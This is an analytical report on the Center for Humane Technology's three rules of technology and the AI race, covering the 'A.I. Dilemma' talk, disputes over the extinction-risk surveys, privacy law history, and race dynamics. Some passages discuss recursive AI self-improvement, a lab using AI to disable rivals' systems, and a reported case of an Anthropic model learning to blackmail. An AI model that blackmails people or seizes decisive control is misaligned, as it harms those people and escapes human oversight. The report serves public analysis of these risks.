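# The Center for Humane Technology's Three Rules of Technology and the AI Race

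## What the three rules say and how the talk argued for them

The three rules of technology are a short argument about how powerful inventions go wrong. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin presented it in their March 2023 talk "The A.I. Dilemma" and applied it to large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies were then adding these systems to search engines and messaging apps.

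Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), an American non-profit, with Randima Fernando in 2018. Its publication *The CHT Perspective* traces the organisation back to Google, where Harris worked as a design ethicist in the early 2010s and wrote a presentation against attention-grabbing design that went viral. CHT first focused on social media and reached a mass audience through the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. It uses "humane technology" to mean technology designed around human needs and weaknesses rather than a single measure, such as time spent on an app. Its staff attribute harm to incentives. They say the engineers who built social media meant no damage, but captured people's attention because the business model rewarded it. Harris and Raskin applied the same reasoning to AI.

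Harris and Raskin gave the talk to audiences in New York, Washington and San Francisco, according to the podcast page, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023). The recording is from San Francisco, where they spoke to technologists and decision-makers on 9 March, and CHT released it as a podcast on 24 March. On 6 April, Raskin and Harris (2023) returned to the rules alone in *Spotlight*, now calling them the "rules of humane tech". CHT has since expanded its teaching, and in June 2026 Raskin and Fernando went through seven principles in Center for Humane Technology's *What Do We Mean by Human Tech?* (2026).

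### The rules as an argument

In CHT's published wording, the first rule is "When we invent a new technology, we uncover a new class of responsibility." The second is "If that technology confers power, it will start a race," and the third is "if we don't coordinate, the race will end in tragedy."

Harris and Raskin used several of these words loosely. In this report, a race is a contest in which each party speeds up or cuts precautions because it fears that a rival will get there first. Firms that improve their products at a comfortable pace are competing but not racing. Coordination is any arrangement that lets rivals hold back together, from a shared norm to an enforced treaty. The racers in AI are chiefly the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models of their time. Harris and Raskin worried most about deployment, which means releasing a system to users, as distinct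 from training it or using it inside the company.

The speakers never defined "tragedy", and whether the third rule holds depends on what the word means. If it covers any harm to anybody, the rule is trivially true, because every important technology hurts someone. If it means extinction, no past race supports the rule. The most useful reading is in between, where a tragedy is an outcome worse for all the racers than one they could have reached together.

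The first rule differs in kind from the other two. It is a claim about duty, so one argues for it by cases, and Harris and Raskin offered the right to privacy, which lawyers worked out only after cameras became cheap. The second and third rules are predictions, and history can count against them. Write P for "the technology confers power", R for "a race starts", C for "the racers coordinate" and T for "tragedy". Then:

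- If P, then R.
- If R and not C, then T.
- So if P and not C, then T.

If AI confers power, the rules imply that AI without coordination ends in tragedy, so avoiding tragedy requires coordination. They do not imply that coordination is enough. Every lab might sign an agreement that sets the wrong speed, or the technology might do its damage at any speed. Harris and Raskin did not claim that coordination is enough, although their comparison with nuclear test-ban treaties could easily suggest it.

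So far this is only a forecast. Turning it into advice requires the first rule, which makes somebody answerable for what a technology does, and a premise that Harris and Raskin mentioned only in passing, that no single player can stop the race. The duty would fall on one lab alone if that lab could end the race by dropping out. If none can, the duty is to seek an agreement, which fits the negotiated slowdown of public deployment that Harris and Raskin proposed.

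The word "will" matters too. If it is taken literally, one powerful technology that set off no race refutes the second rule, and one uncoordinated race that ended tolerably refutes the third. Most people would probably read both rules as tendencies, which makes them harder to refute but weakens the conclusion they support. Suppose, for illustration, that powerful technologies start races 70% of the time and that uncoordinated races end badly 70% of the time. About half of all cases would then end in tragedy. With stakes as high as Harris and Raskin had in mind, that would still be reason enough to act.

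### The evidence in the talk

In *The Ai Dilemma*, Harris and Raskin spent most of the hour on the premise that AI confers power, and more of it every month. They said the change began in 2017 with the transformer, a design that lets researchers treat images, sound and even DNA as kinds of language, so that an advance in one field becomes an advance in all. They also said models gain abilities nobody predicted, such as arithmetic, answering questions in Persian, and a grasp of research-level chemistry that people noticed in ChatGPT only after its release. They pointed to models that generate their own training data, and contrasted this with nuclear weapons, which do not build stronger ones.

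To argue that there is an AI race, Harris and Raskin pointed to the speed of deployment. Facebook took four and a half years to reach 100 million users, Instagram two and a half, and ChatGPT two months. Those figures are better evidence of demand than of a race, since a product without rivals might spread just as fast. Snapchat is a better example. The company had put a chatbot into an app with many teenage users, and when one of the speakers posed as a child and described being groomed by an adult, the bot replied with friendly encouragement. Harris and Raskin attributed the release to fear of losing to competitors, which is the motive a race requires, but they inferred that motive.

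The talk's main evidence of danger was the statistic that half of AI researchers saw a 10% or greater chance that humans go extinct because they cannot control AI. Harris and Raskin asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half of its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing with everyone on board.

Oddly, they also told the audience that they had not come to talk about an "AGI apocalypse", in which a machine smarter than humans escapes control. They focused on scams, automated blackmail, cyberweapons and a public unable to tell real from fake. The statistic made the talk graver but didn't support either of its predictions. A race could leave every racer worse off even if there were no risk of extinction, and a lab with no rivals could still build something it cannot control.

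### The dispute over the survey

The number comes from a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. Respondents gave a probability for extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, but Harris and Raskin mentioned only extinction. The question was also about future advanced systems, whereas their plane analogy applied the answers to the chatbots that the public was adopting in March 2023.

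Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, called the claim false in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. AI Impacts had contacted researchers from two conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded. Only 162 answered the question that Harris and Raskin quoted, and 81 of those put the probability at 10% or higher. She wrote that it was "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers. She also objected to the vagueness of "disempowerment", the missing time frame, the lack of peer review and the funders, several of whom are known for their interest in existential risk.

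Eighty-one out of 162 is exactly half, so the quarrel is about whom the 162 represent. Grace's team ran a much larger survey in October 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, had 2,778 responses from authors at six publication venues and repeated the question, with these results:

| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 | 2023 |
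|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 answers, median 5%, mean 15.7% | 1,321 answers, median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI (the talk's figure) | 162 answers, median 10%, mean 20.5% | 661 answers, median 10%, mean 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | no such question | 655 answers, median 5%, mean 14.4% |

This answers the complaint about sample size, which was never the strongest one. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that the software gave each question to a random subset of respondents, so the 162 did not select themselves out of concern about extinction. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The complaint about peer review no longer applies either, because Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in the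 *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025.

The objection about non-response is harder to dismiss. The 2023 survey's response rate was 15%, a little below the rate Weiss-Blatt criticised. Grace replies that large surveys of specialists usually do no better, that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Her best evidence is that respondents who had given little or very little thought to smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, so worried enthusiasts did not produce that result. But she is defending the 5% median, and Harris and Raskin's "half at 10%" depends on the one question wording that produced a median of 10%.

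Loss of control is only one way AI advances could end in catastrophe, so its probability cannot be higher than the probability for AI advances in general. Yet in both years, respondents as a group gave a higher probability when the question specified loss of control. Different people saw the different versions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the change in wording was enough to double the median. Grace and colleagues state that such framing effects count against the accuracy of the forecasts, and they cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI varied by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. Grace also concedes that nobody knows how much of the probability refers to literal extinction, and that "risk of extinction" can be a misleading summary.

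Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar criticism of the 2023 survey's funding, tying it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good and has come to treat AI as an existential threat. Grace answers that money for such work was easy to find and that much of it went on $50 payments to respondents, which someone who wanted a skewed sample would have had little reason to make. The source of the funding is a reason to check the survey's method, and Weiss-Blatt could do so because AI Impacts had published the anonymised answers.

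A defensible version of the statistic would be that in 2022 and again in 2023, about half of the researchers who answered one form of the question gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or a comparable loss of human power. That is still alarming, but the talk left out that in 2023, 68.3% of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones. They also disagreed about slowing down. Asked what pace of progress would make them most optimistic, 34.7% chose slower, 38.4% faster and 26.9% the current speed. There was no majority for slowing down even though the question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, which removed the fear of losing to a rival as a reason to oppose it.

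Opinion may have changed since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November 2026 that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys did not put the same questions to the same population, so their results don't establish a trend, and Grace had not yet published her own 2024 round when she wrote her defence in October 2025. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) addresses two of Weiss-Blatt's complaints by fixing a period and defining the harm. Over three rounds of questions in late 2025, its 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 risks each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. The study defined catastrophe as something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is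 far short of extinction.

Who counts as an expert is still disputed. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. They may not have encountered the arguments, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. Among the AI developers whom the talk compared to a plane's engineers, an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, but this is only one person's estimate.

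### The charge of spreading panic

Other critics objected to the tone. The technology journalist Steven Levy attended one of the presentations and wrote about it in Wired in March 2023, under the headline "How to Start an AI Panic". The Daily Beast's *The Social Media Panicmongers Have Pivoted to AI* calls his article scathing and takes his side. As quoted in Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Levy agreed that AI calls for a thoughtful rollout, but argued that people find it hard to think clearly about something that speakers present as the apocalypse. Harris and Raskin did use alarming language. They said that 2024 would be the last human election, and only then explained that they meant the side with more computing power would win later elections.

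Weiss-Blatt, who wrote the *Playbook*, goes further and accuses Harris of running "Panic-as-a-Business". She lists the marks of an "AI doomer", including the demand that AI be stopped, and concludes that Harris has all of them. The talk does not support that conclusion, since Harris and Raskin told their audience that they did not want AI research or development to stop and that they did not know what the answers were.

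She criticised CHT again in 2026 over *The AI Doc*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell whose producers chose the subject after watching "The A.I. Dilemma". In Techdirt's *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, she objects that the film presents Harris as a moderate between doomers and enthusiasts, although CHT had taken $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk. The money was partly for "messaging cohesion" among people worried about that risk. She also disputes three factual claims, including one by Jeffrey Ladish, whom she links to CHT, that an Anthropic model had learned to blackmail on its own. She says the researchers tried hundreds of prompts to get that behaviour.

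If Weiss-Blatt is right on every count, audiences should trust CHT's numbers less and look harder at its funding. Her criticisms would not weaken the three rules, because the rules don't depend on the survey, the film or the speakers' motives. A critic of the rules would have to give an example of a powerful technology that started no race, or of an uncoordinated race that ended well. Weiss-Blatt gives neither, and she ends her review by warning that the Chinese Communist Party "is racing ahead" while Western filmmakers make documentaries about doom.

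## Rule one: a new technology creates new responsibilities

To illustrate the first rule, Harris and Raskin said in the Center for Humane Technology talk that nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras came onto the market, and nobody needed a right to be forgotten until computers could store information about people forever. They then applied the rule to AI. Researchers had scanned people's brains while showing them pictures, and had trained a model to reconstruct the pictures from the scans alone. No law covered a right to one's own thoughts, because nobody had needed that right before.

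The rule could mean that a technology creates a duty that did not exist before, or that the duty is old and the technology exposes a situation that existing law fails to cover. CHT's verb, "uncover", suggests an old duty. But the speakers also said that Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, had to invent the right to privacy essentially "from scratch", which suggests a new one. If the duty is new, a company can fairly say that it broke no rule before legislators wrote one, whereas if the duty is old, courts can enforce it at once and the company should have known better.

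### Cameras and the right to privacy

For most of the nineteenth century, a photographer needed a heavy, expensive camera and a sitter willing to pose. According to *Privacy's Other Path* (Richards and Solove, 2007), the Eastman Kodak Company changed that in 1884 with a cheap "snap camera" that let amateurs take candid pictures. Between 1850 and 1890, the number of newspapers also rose from 100 to 900, and their readership grew from about 800,000 to more than 8 million. In *The Right to Privacy* (1890), Brandeis and his law partner, Warren, complained about both developments, so the camera was only part of the problem they wanted to solve.

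Warren and Brandeis argued that existing law already contained a principle that could protect privacy. Under the common law, which judges build up case by case, people could stop others from publishing their private letters and diaries, however worthless as literature. Courts usually called this a property right, but Warren and Brandeis argued that property could not explain the decisions. In *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English court had barred a publisher from printing even a description of etchings that Queen Victoria and Prince Albert had made for their own pleasure, although a description copies nothing. They also imagined a man who notes in his diary that he did not dine with his wife. If he can stop a stranger from publishing the entry, he is protecting the fact it records. They concluded that judges had been defending an "inviolate personality", and that the law had "no new principle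 to formulate" in extending the protection to a person's appearance.

The camera mattered because it made an older safeguard, contract law, inadequate. In 1888 an English court stopped a photographer from selling a woman's portrait because he had broken an implied term of their contract. When the judge asked what would happen if somebody took the negative "on the sly", her lawyer conceded that there would be no contract to rely on. By 1890, anyone with a snap camera could take a photograph that way.

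So by Warren and Brandeis's own account, they did not invent the right to privacy "from scratch." Their account deserves some suspicion, since lawyers who want judges to adopt a new rule have every reason to present it as an old one. They admitted that the law gave no compensation for hurt feelings alone, which is often the only injury a candid photograph causes. But Richards and Solove also reject the story that Warren and Brandeis invented the right. By 1890 judges already had a large body of confidentiality law, covering letters, telegrams, government records and blackmail, and Warren and Brandeis steered American law away from it. English judges started from the same *Prince Albert* case, refused to adopt the American privacy rights and expanded confidentiality instead. In England a friend or former spouse who reveals a secret can be liable, whereas the prevailing American view is that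 people who share secrets accept the risk of betrayal.

England and the United States had the same cameras and many of the same precedents, but they ended up with different duties. Cameras exposed a gap in the law, and people had to choose how to fill it. This counts against the word "uncover", which implies that the right responsibility is already there to be found.

### Cheap storage and the right to be forgotten

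The right to be forgotten has a similar history. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, objected that a Google search for his name led to old newspaper notices about his debts. In May 2014, the European Court of Justice ruled in *Google Spain SL and Google Inc v Gonzales* that a search engine may have to remove such links even when the pages are accurate and lawful. The court based this on fundamental rights and a 1995 data-protection directive, which predates Google. The directive required companies to keep personal data relevant and to hold it no longer than necessary. The court reasoned that accurate data can fail that test over time, even if the company first processed it lawfully.

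The judges found the harm in search more than in storage. Anyone who searches for a name gets a structured profile of that person, assembled from facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The judges let the newspaper keep its archive online but made the record harder to find, so cheap storage only partly explains the new responsibility.

Google argued that it neither knew about nor controlled the personal data on other people's pages. The European Court of Justice ruled that a search engine's operator decides why and how it processes that data, and is therefore responsible for that processing. The European Commission agreed that the operator was responsible, but argued that people could not demand removal merely because they wanted something forgotten. JD Supra's *Court defines its territorial reach* called the judgment surprising. Reformers were still proposing a right to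 be forgotten when the judges in effect declared that it already existed.

The right is in Article 17 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the GDPR. The article deals with storage by letting people require a company to erase their data when, for example, the company no longer needs it or they withdraw their consent. There are exceptions for free expression, public health, archives and legal claims.

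In both of the talk's examples, lawyers reached a new right by extending an old principle, far enough that informed people disagreed about whether the extension was justified. The two readings of the rule are therefore closer than they first appear. This history also helps CHT's case more than the idea that responsibilities are created "from scratch", because it means a company can't excuse itself just by pointing out that nobody has passed a law about its product.

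### Who has to find the responsibility

Harris and Raskin gave technologists the job of helping to find the new responsibilities and the laws to go with them. In both of their examples, other people did this work. Two lawyers made the case against intrusive photography, and a private citizen brought the complaint against Google, which fought him. The Center for Humane Technology's more recent *Areas of Work* assigns the duty to developers, policymakers and civil society, and includes anticipating harms. Sharing the duty this widely is probably fair, but it makes it hard to say who has failed in it.

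Raskin's own career shows how little control an inventor may have over how an invention is used. He invented infinite scroll, which keeps loading new material so that the user never reaches the end of a page. In Center for Humane Technology's *What Do We Mean by Humane Tech?*, he says he invented it before social media, then watched social media companies use it to hurt people. He estimates that it wastes about 100,000 human lifetimes every week. If a lifetime is 80 years, that is two hours a day for each of five billion people. This is roughly all the time the world spends on social media, so infinite scroll cannot account for all of it. His lesson, "Intentions are eaten by incentives", does not depend on the number.

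He could not take the idea back once others had copied it. Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer whom the Center for Humane Technology featured in the same episode, was better placed. He noticed that the site's recommendations were drifting towards extreme videos, and seven other engineers helped him work on alternatives. His managers told him that they cared only about watch time. Chaslot had identified the responsibility, as the rule asks technologists to do, but he had no authority to act on it. For the duty to change anything, it has to fall on the company, which has both the knowledge and the authority.

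Even a willing company faces a dilemma that David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. Harris and Raskin said that social media had become "entangled" with childhood, journalism and elections, and they wanted to act on AI before the same thing happened. They said less about how to foresee harm. They announced that 2023 was the year in which "all content-based verification breaks", because software could copy a voice from three seconds of audio. They were right to expect voice-cloning fraud, but "all" was far too strong.

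CHT's best reply is that people can foresee the effect of an incentive without foreseeing every invention. Fernando argues in the Center for Humane Technology episode that anyone who asks what drives a system can usually tell whether it will do more good or harm, and can correct it sooner. For example, the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll found that casino designers had learned to maximise "time on device" by controlling glare and noise so that gamblers would not tire. Someone who knew that could have guessed what a company selling advertisements would do with infinite scroll. The reply is weaker where no commercial motive makes the harm predictable, as with the chemistry skills that people noticed in ChatGPT only after its release.

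Harms can also be corrected late, as in Fernando's example of car safety, which manufacturers neglected until public pressure, insurers and regulators changed their incentives. But this takes a long time, and people are hurt in the meantime. In the Center for Humane Technology's April 2026 episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*, Harris recalls that he and Raskin were already talking in 2013 about the need for a "big tobacco trial" over social media's engagement model. He says the trial is now happening, 13 years later.

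### New and old duties in 2026

The clearest new duty of 2026 is the European Union's ban on AI "nudification", which began to apply on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the text, under which nobody may sell or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate or sexually explicit images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

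In 1890, Warren and Brandeis were already objecting to the unauthorised circulation of portraits, and to depictions of women "colored to suit a gross and depraved imagination". Their article proposed damages and, in a few cases, an injunction against the person who published the picture, but no duty for camera makers to prevent the abuse. *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) reports that the EU ban applies both to systems built for nudification and to systems that a company puts on the market without reasonable safety measures. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) gives safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures. The maker of a general-purpose image generator must therefore prevent the abuse before anyone suffers it.

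Making the duty law has not yet done much. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still online in the EU on the afternoon the ban took effect, citing research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. One day is too soon to judge a law, and the Commission has formally asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are keeping such tools from spreading. Legislators were less eager to impose other duties. The same regulation gives industry up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act’s Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026).

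In the United States, the main dispute is over whether old duties already apply. Manufacturers have long been liable for defective products, but *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, reports that courts are unsure whether an AI model is a product and that developers argue it is not. The paper proposes a state law to settle the question. The institute has funded CHT, so the two are not independent sources, but CHT encountered the argument in its work on the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after an intimate relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. Camille Carlton, CHT's policy director, says in the Center for Humane Technology episode that the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would define AI as a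 product.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, would rather extend negligence law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others. Courts would widen that duty to cover economic or emotional injury when a model behaves much like a human committing a serious wrong. Warren and Brandeis took the same approach to an earlier technology and faced the same obstacle, the law's reluctance to compensate mental injury.

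### From novelty to power

CHT now leans towards the view that the duty is old. The fifth of its seven principles, from June 2026, is "Match Power with Responsibility". In the Center for Humane Technology episode, Raskin illustrates it by asking what social media executives would change if their children had to use the products for eight hours a day. He calls liability "ethics with teeth" and says the idea "isn't new" because medicine, aviation and construction already have a duty of care. In 2023, he and Harris had instead emphasised the laws and rights that people had to invent once a new technology arrived.

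Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Roadmap*, released in April 2026, also changes what triggers the duty. Under its rule, a company's obligation to prevent foreseeable harm grows with how much its technology shapes people's lives at scale. This is a better rule than the one in the talk, because a new gadget that hardly anyone uses creates few responsibilities, while an old product can acquire serious ones as it spreads, as Google's search engine did.

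It is less clear how far the duty should reach. The word "foreseeable" limits it to harms that a careful company could have predicted, which partly answers Collingridge's objection. In the Center for Humane Technology episode, Raskin suggests a much stricter duty, under which whoever trains a model would somehow become responsible for anything people do with it. That would fall hardest on developers who publish their models for anyone to download, since they cannot monitor or withdraw them afterwards. The Center for Humane Technology's *Reclaiming Our Humanity Today* asks companies to take reasonable steps "to keep our humanity safe", which no court could apply without a much narrower definition.

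Under all of these formulations, liability is also limited because courts mostly act after the damage is done. For harms too large to compensate, CHT wants companies to demonstrate safety before release. Fernando praises Anthropic for withholding Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, so that defenders could strengthen their systems first. But he expects the advantage to be temporary, because every AI company "is always in a race" and the others will catch up.

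## Rule two: a technology that confers power starts a race

Fernando's remark that every AI company "is always in a race" assumes that the second rule is true. In the 2023 talk, Harris and Raskin stated the rule in one sentence and did not explain how power leads to a race. Harris came closer to an explanation in an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), where he used the example of autoplay. A video app that starts the next clip automatically keeps its viewers longer. Competing apps lose viewers until they copy the feature. Soon every app has autoplay, which helps each company in the short term but hurts everybody in the long term.

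Power leads to a race when the advantage depends on being ahead of others, when rivals can see it, and when they lose something by waiting. CHT's word "power" is too broad, because only power over rivals gives anyone a reason to race. A vaccine gives a country power over a disease and works just as well if the neighbours have it too, whereas a better missile is worth most while the neighbours lack one. Rivals also act on what they believe, so a false report of somebody's advantage can start a race as easily as a true one.

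Harris uses Anthropic to illustrate what a company loses by waiting. Anthropic wants to be the careful lab, but if it releases weaker models than its competitors, or releases them later, it loses users, investors and its place in policy discussions. Its caution then doesn't affect how anyone else builds AI.

### Attention, intimacy and the first chatbots

In the Center for Humane Technology talk, the speakers used social media's race for attention as the model for all later races. They called it a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" and blamed it for addiction, shortened attention spans, polarisation and a breakdown of democracy.

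The race itself is fairly well established. When TikTok's endless short videos became popular, Instagram responded with Reels in 2020 and YouTube with Shorts soon afterwards. Chaslot's managers at YouTube cared only about watch time, as the rule predicts, but a company with no competitors would also want more watch time in order to sell more advertising.

People disagree much more about the harm. In another April 2026 interview, also transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Harris said that "literally everything" CHT had predicted about social media had happened, though he added that it had foreseen the direction and not every detail. Experimental results are more mixed. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Those who left were slightly happier and less polarised on policy,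 but they also knew less about the news. In a study published in *Science* in 2023, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones for three months around the 2020 election. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

So the ranking algorithms hold people's attention, and heavy use probably makes some people a little less happy. The algorithms' effect on polarisation is still in dispute. CHT can fairly reply that these experiments took some people off Facebook or changed their feeds for three months at most, while its claim is about what happens when politicians and newspapers spend years adapting to the algorithm, which nobody can test by experiment. The second rule doesn't depend on the answer, because it predicts only that a race begins.

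Harris and Raskin expected chatbots to turn the race for attention into a "race to intimacy", won by whichever chatbot became a person's closest confidant. They gave the example of Replika, a company that sells chatbot friends. The prediction is plausible because people can divide an evening between several video apps, but would lose a lot by leaving a chatbot that remembers years of their confidences, so companies have more reason to reach them first. Harris now goes further. In the Making Sense interview, he blames the arms race for copyright infringement, mass joblessness and teenage suicides linked to chatbots, and calls it "the only story that matters". The race can't explain all of this, since a chatbot company without competitors would still earn more from people who used its product compulsively.

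The launches of early 2023 are better evidence. Microsoft had begun adding its new chatbot to the Windows 11 taskbar about a week before the talk, and Harris and Raskin said that its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had called the pace frantic. Nadella had told The Verge in February that he wanted people to know "we made them dance", meaning Google. This sounds more like ambition than fear, but Google was afraid. In the 2026 Masters of Scale interview *The race no one can win*, Raskin says that Google held back a model at least as good as ChatGPT until OpenAI released theirs. He adds that OpenAI hurried because it had heard that Anthropic was thinking of releasing a model.

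Raskin did not witness any of these decisions. If his account is right, it shows the mechanism more clearly than Snapchat's chatbot does, because Google had chosen to wait and changed course when a rival acted. It also shows that a rumour can be enough to start a race, since one about Anthropic hurried OpenAI.

### When AI helps to build AI

Harris and Raskin thought AI races would be stronger than earlier ones, and called AI an arms race "to strengthen every other arms race". They cited models that write their own training data, a tool that made a quarter of a body of code run two and a half times faster, and OpenAI's Whisper, which turns speech into text and so lets developers train models on podcasts and videos.

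By 2026 Raskin had made this into an argument about how far ahead the winner could get. In the Masters of Scale interview, he says that the labs are competing to automate programming first because a lab that can do so can go on to automate AI research. Better models then do better research, which produces better models, and whoever starts the loop first may get a "runaway lead" and be able to disable everyone else's systems. A company that falls behind in an ordinary race can hope to catch up later, but if Raskin is right, a lab that falls behind in this one may never get the chance, so waiting is far riskier. He reports that people inside the companies plan to race to the edge of a cliff, turn round, stop their rivals with the weapons they have gained on the way, and only then stop themselves. CHT calls this the "Mission Impossible plan".

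The best evidence on the loop comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI assistance. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other labs' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

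The 80% is open to question. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress depends on research labour *L* and on the computing power *C* available for experiments:

progress ∝ *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If AI assistance doubles the effective labour and computing power stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the pace through labour alone, a lab would need about 3.5 times as much. Tadepalli argues that companies have a strong incentive to give researchers more computing power as they become more productive, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once this extra computing power is counted. That would make the race depend more on chips, which rivals can also buy and governments can restrict.

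It doesn't follow from either calculation that a lead grows. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, but a lead grows only if the leader speeds up more than its pursuers. If a lab is six months behind the leader and both double their speed, the trailing lab will reach the leader's present position in three months. A runaway lead requires the leader's AI to be better at research than anyone else's, and the leader to keep both the model and its methods to itself.

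Anthropic behaves as though this matters. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said the redactions removed information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic would have had less reason to do so if it did not think it was in a race. The second rule applies as long as the labs believe a lead could grow.

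### Powerful technologies that nobody raced for

CHT says that a technology that confers power "will" start a race. But Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, lists technologies that people have restrained or barely pursued despite their apparent value, including geoengineering, human cloning and some recombinant DNA experiments. She concludes that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces they act against are "feebler than commonly thought".

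Many of her examples do not test CHT's rule. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, when the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide, but a vaccine gives nobody power over a rival. The history of penicillin is more relevant, because it suggests that rivals need to see an advantage before they race. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious effort to develop a drug from it until 1939.

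Human germline editing, which changes genes that children will inherit, is a harder case for CHT's rule. A country that used it to produce healthier or cleverer citizens might gain a large advantage over its neighbours. Grace notes that hardly anyone pursues it, even though countries have not explicitly agreed to hold back. When the scientist He Jiankui edited the genes of babies in China, the authorities imprisoned him. The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3* discusses his case in relation to whether China would really race for AI.

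CHT could answer that a shared taboo is a form of coordination. That would defend the third rule but not the second, under which the race starts first and coordination decides how it ends. A better explanation is that germline editing may confer power but gives nobody a reason to hurry. Edited children would take 20 years to grow up, nobody knows how to edit for intelligence, and a country that waited would lose very little because it could copy whatever worked.

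The history of biological weapons offers evidence both for and against the rule. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American offensive programme without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same, which counts against the rule. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so a lead in germ warfare would have added little, and Grace herself wonders whether such weapons are useful at all. But the Soviet Union kept racing after the United States had stopped. It signed the 1972 treaty banning the weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged only in 1992. Ken Alibek, who had been one of the programme's senior scientists, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon.

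The second rule therefore describes a tendency. It is strong when being ahead brings quick benefits, rivals believe that it does, and those who wait cannot easily catch up. It is weak when any of these conditions is missing. The tendency probably looks stronger than it is, because the races became famous and the technologies that nobody built left little to study. Commercial chatbots met the conditions in 2023, and automated AI research may meet them even better.

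### The United States and China

Near the end of the talk, Harris and Raskin addressed the objection that if America slows down, China will win. They replied that reckless release would itself make America lose, because a democracy cannot function once its shared culture becomes incoherent. They also said that the Chinese government was keeping large language models from the public because it could not stop them from discussing Tiananmen Square. Chinese developers followed American developers closely and learned most from models that anyone could download. Meta had released a model to researchers 13 days before the talk, and it had leaked within days. On this view, America could slow public release, continue its research "as fast as possible" and keep its lead.

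In May 2023, the Center for Humane Technology listed "we can't afford to pause or slow down" as a myth in *AI Myths and Misconceptions*. It answered that the contest should be over who can safely harness AI within their society, and that the West's haste was helping China catch up.

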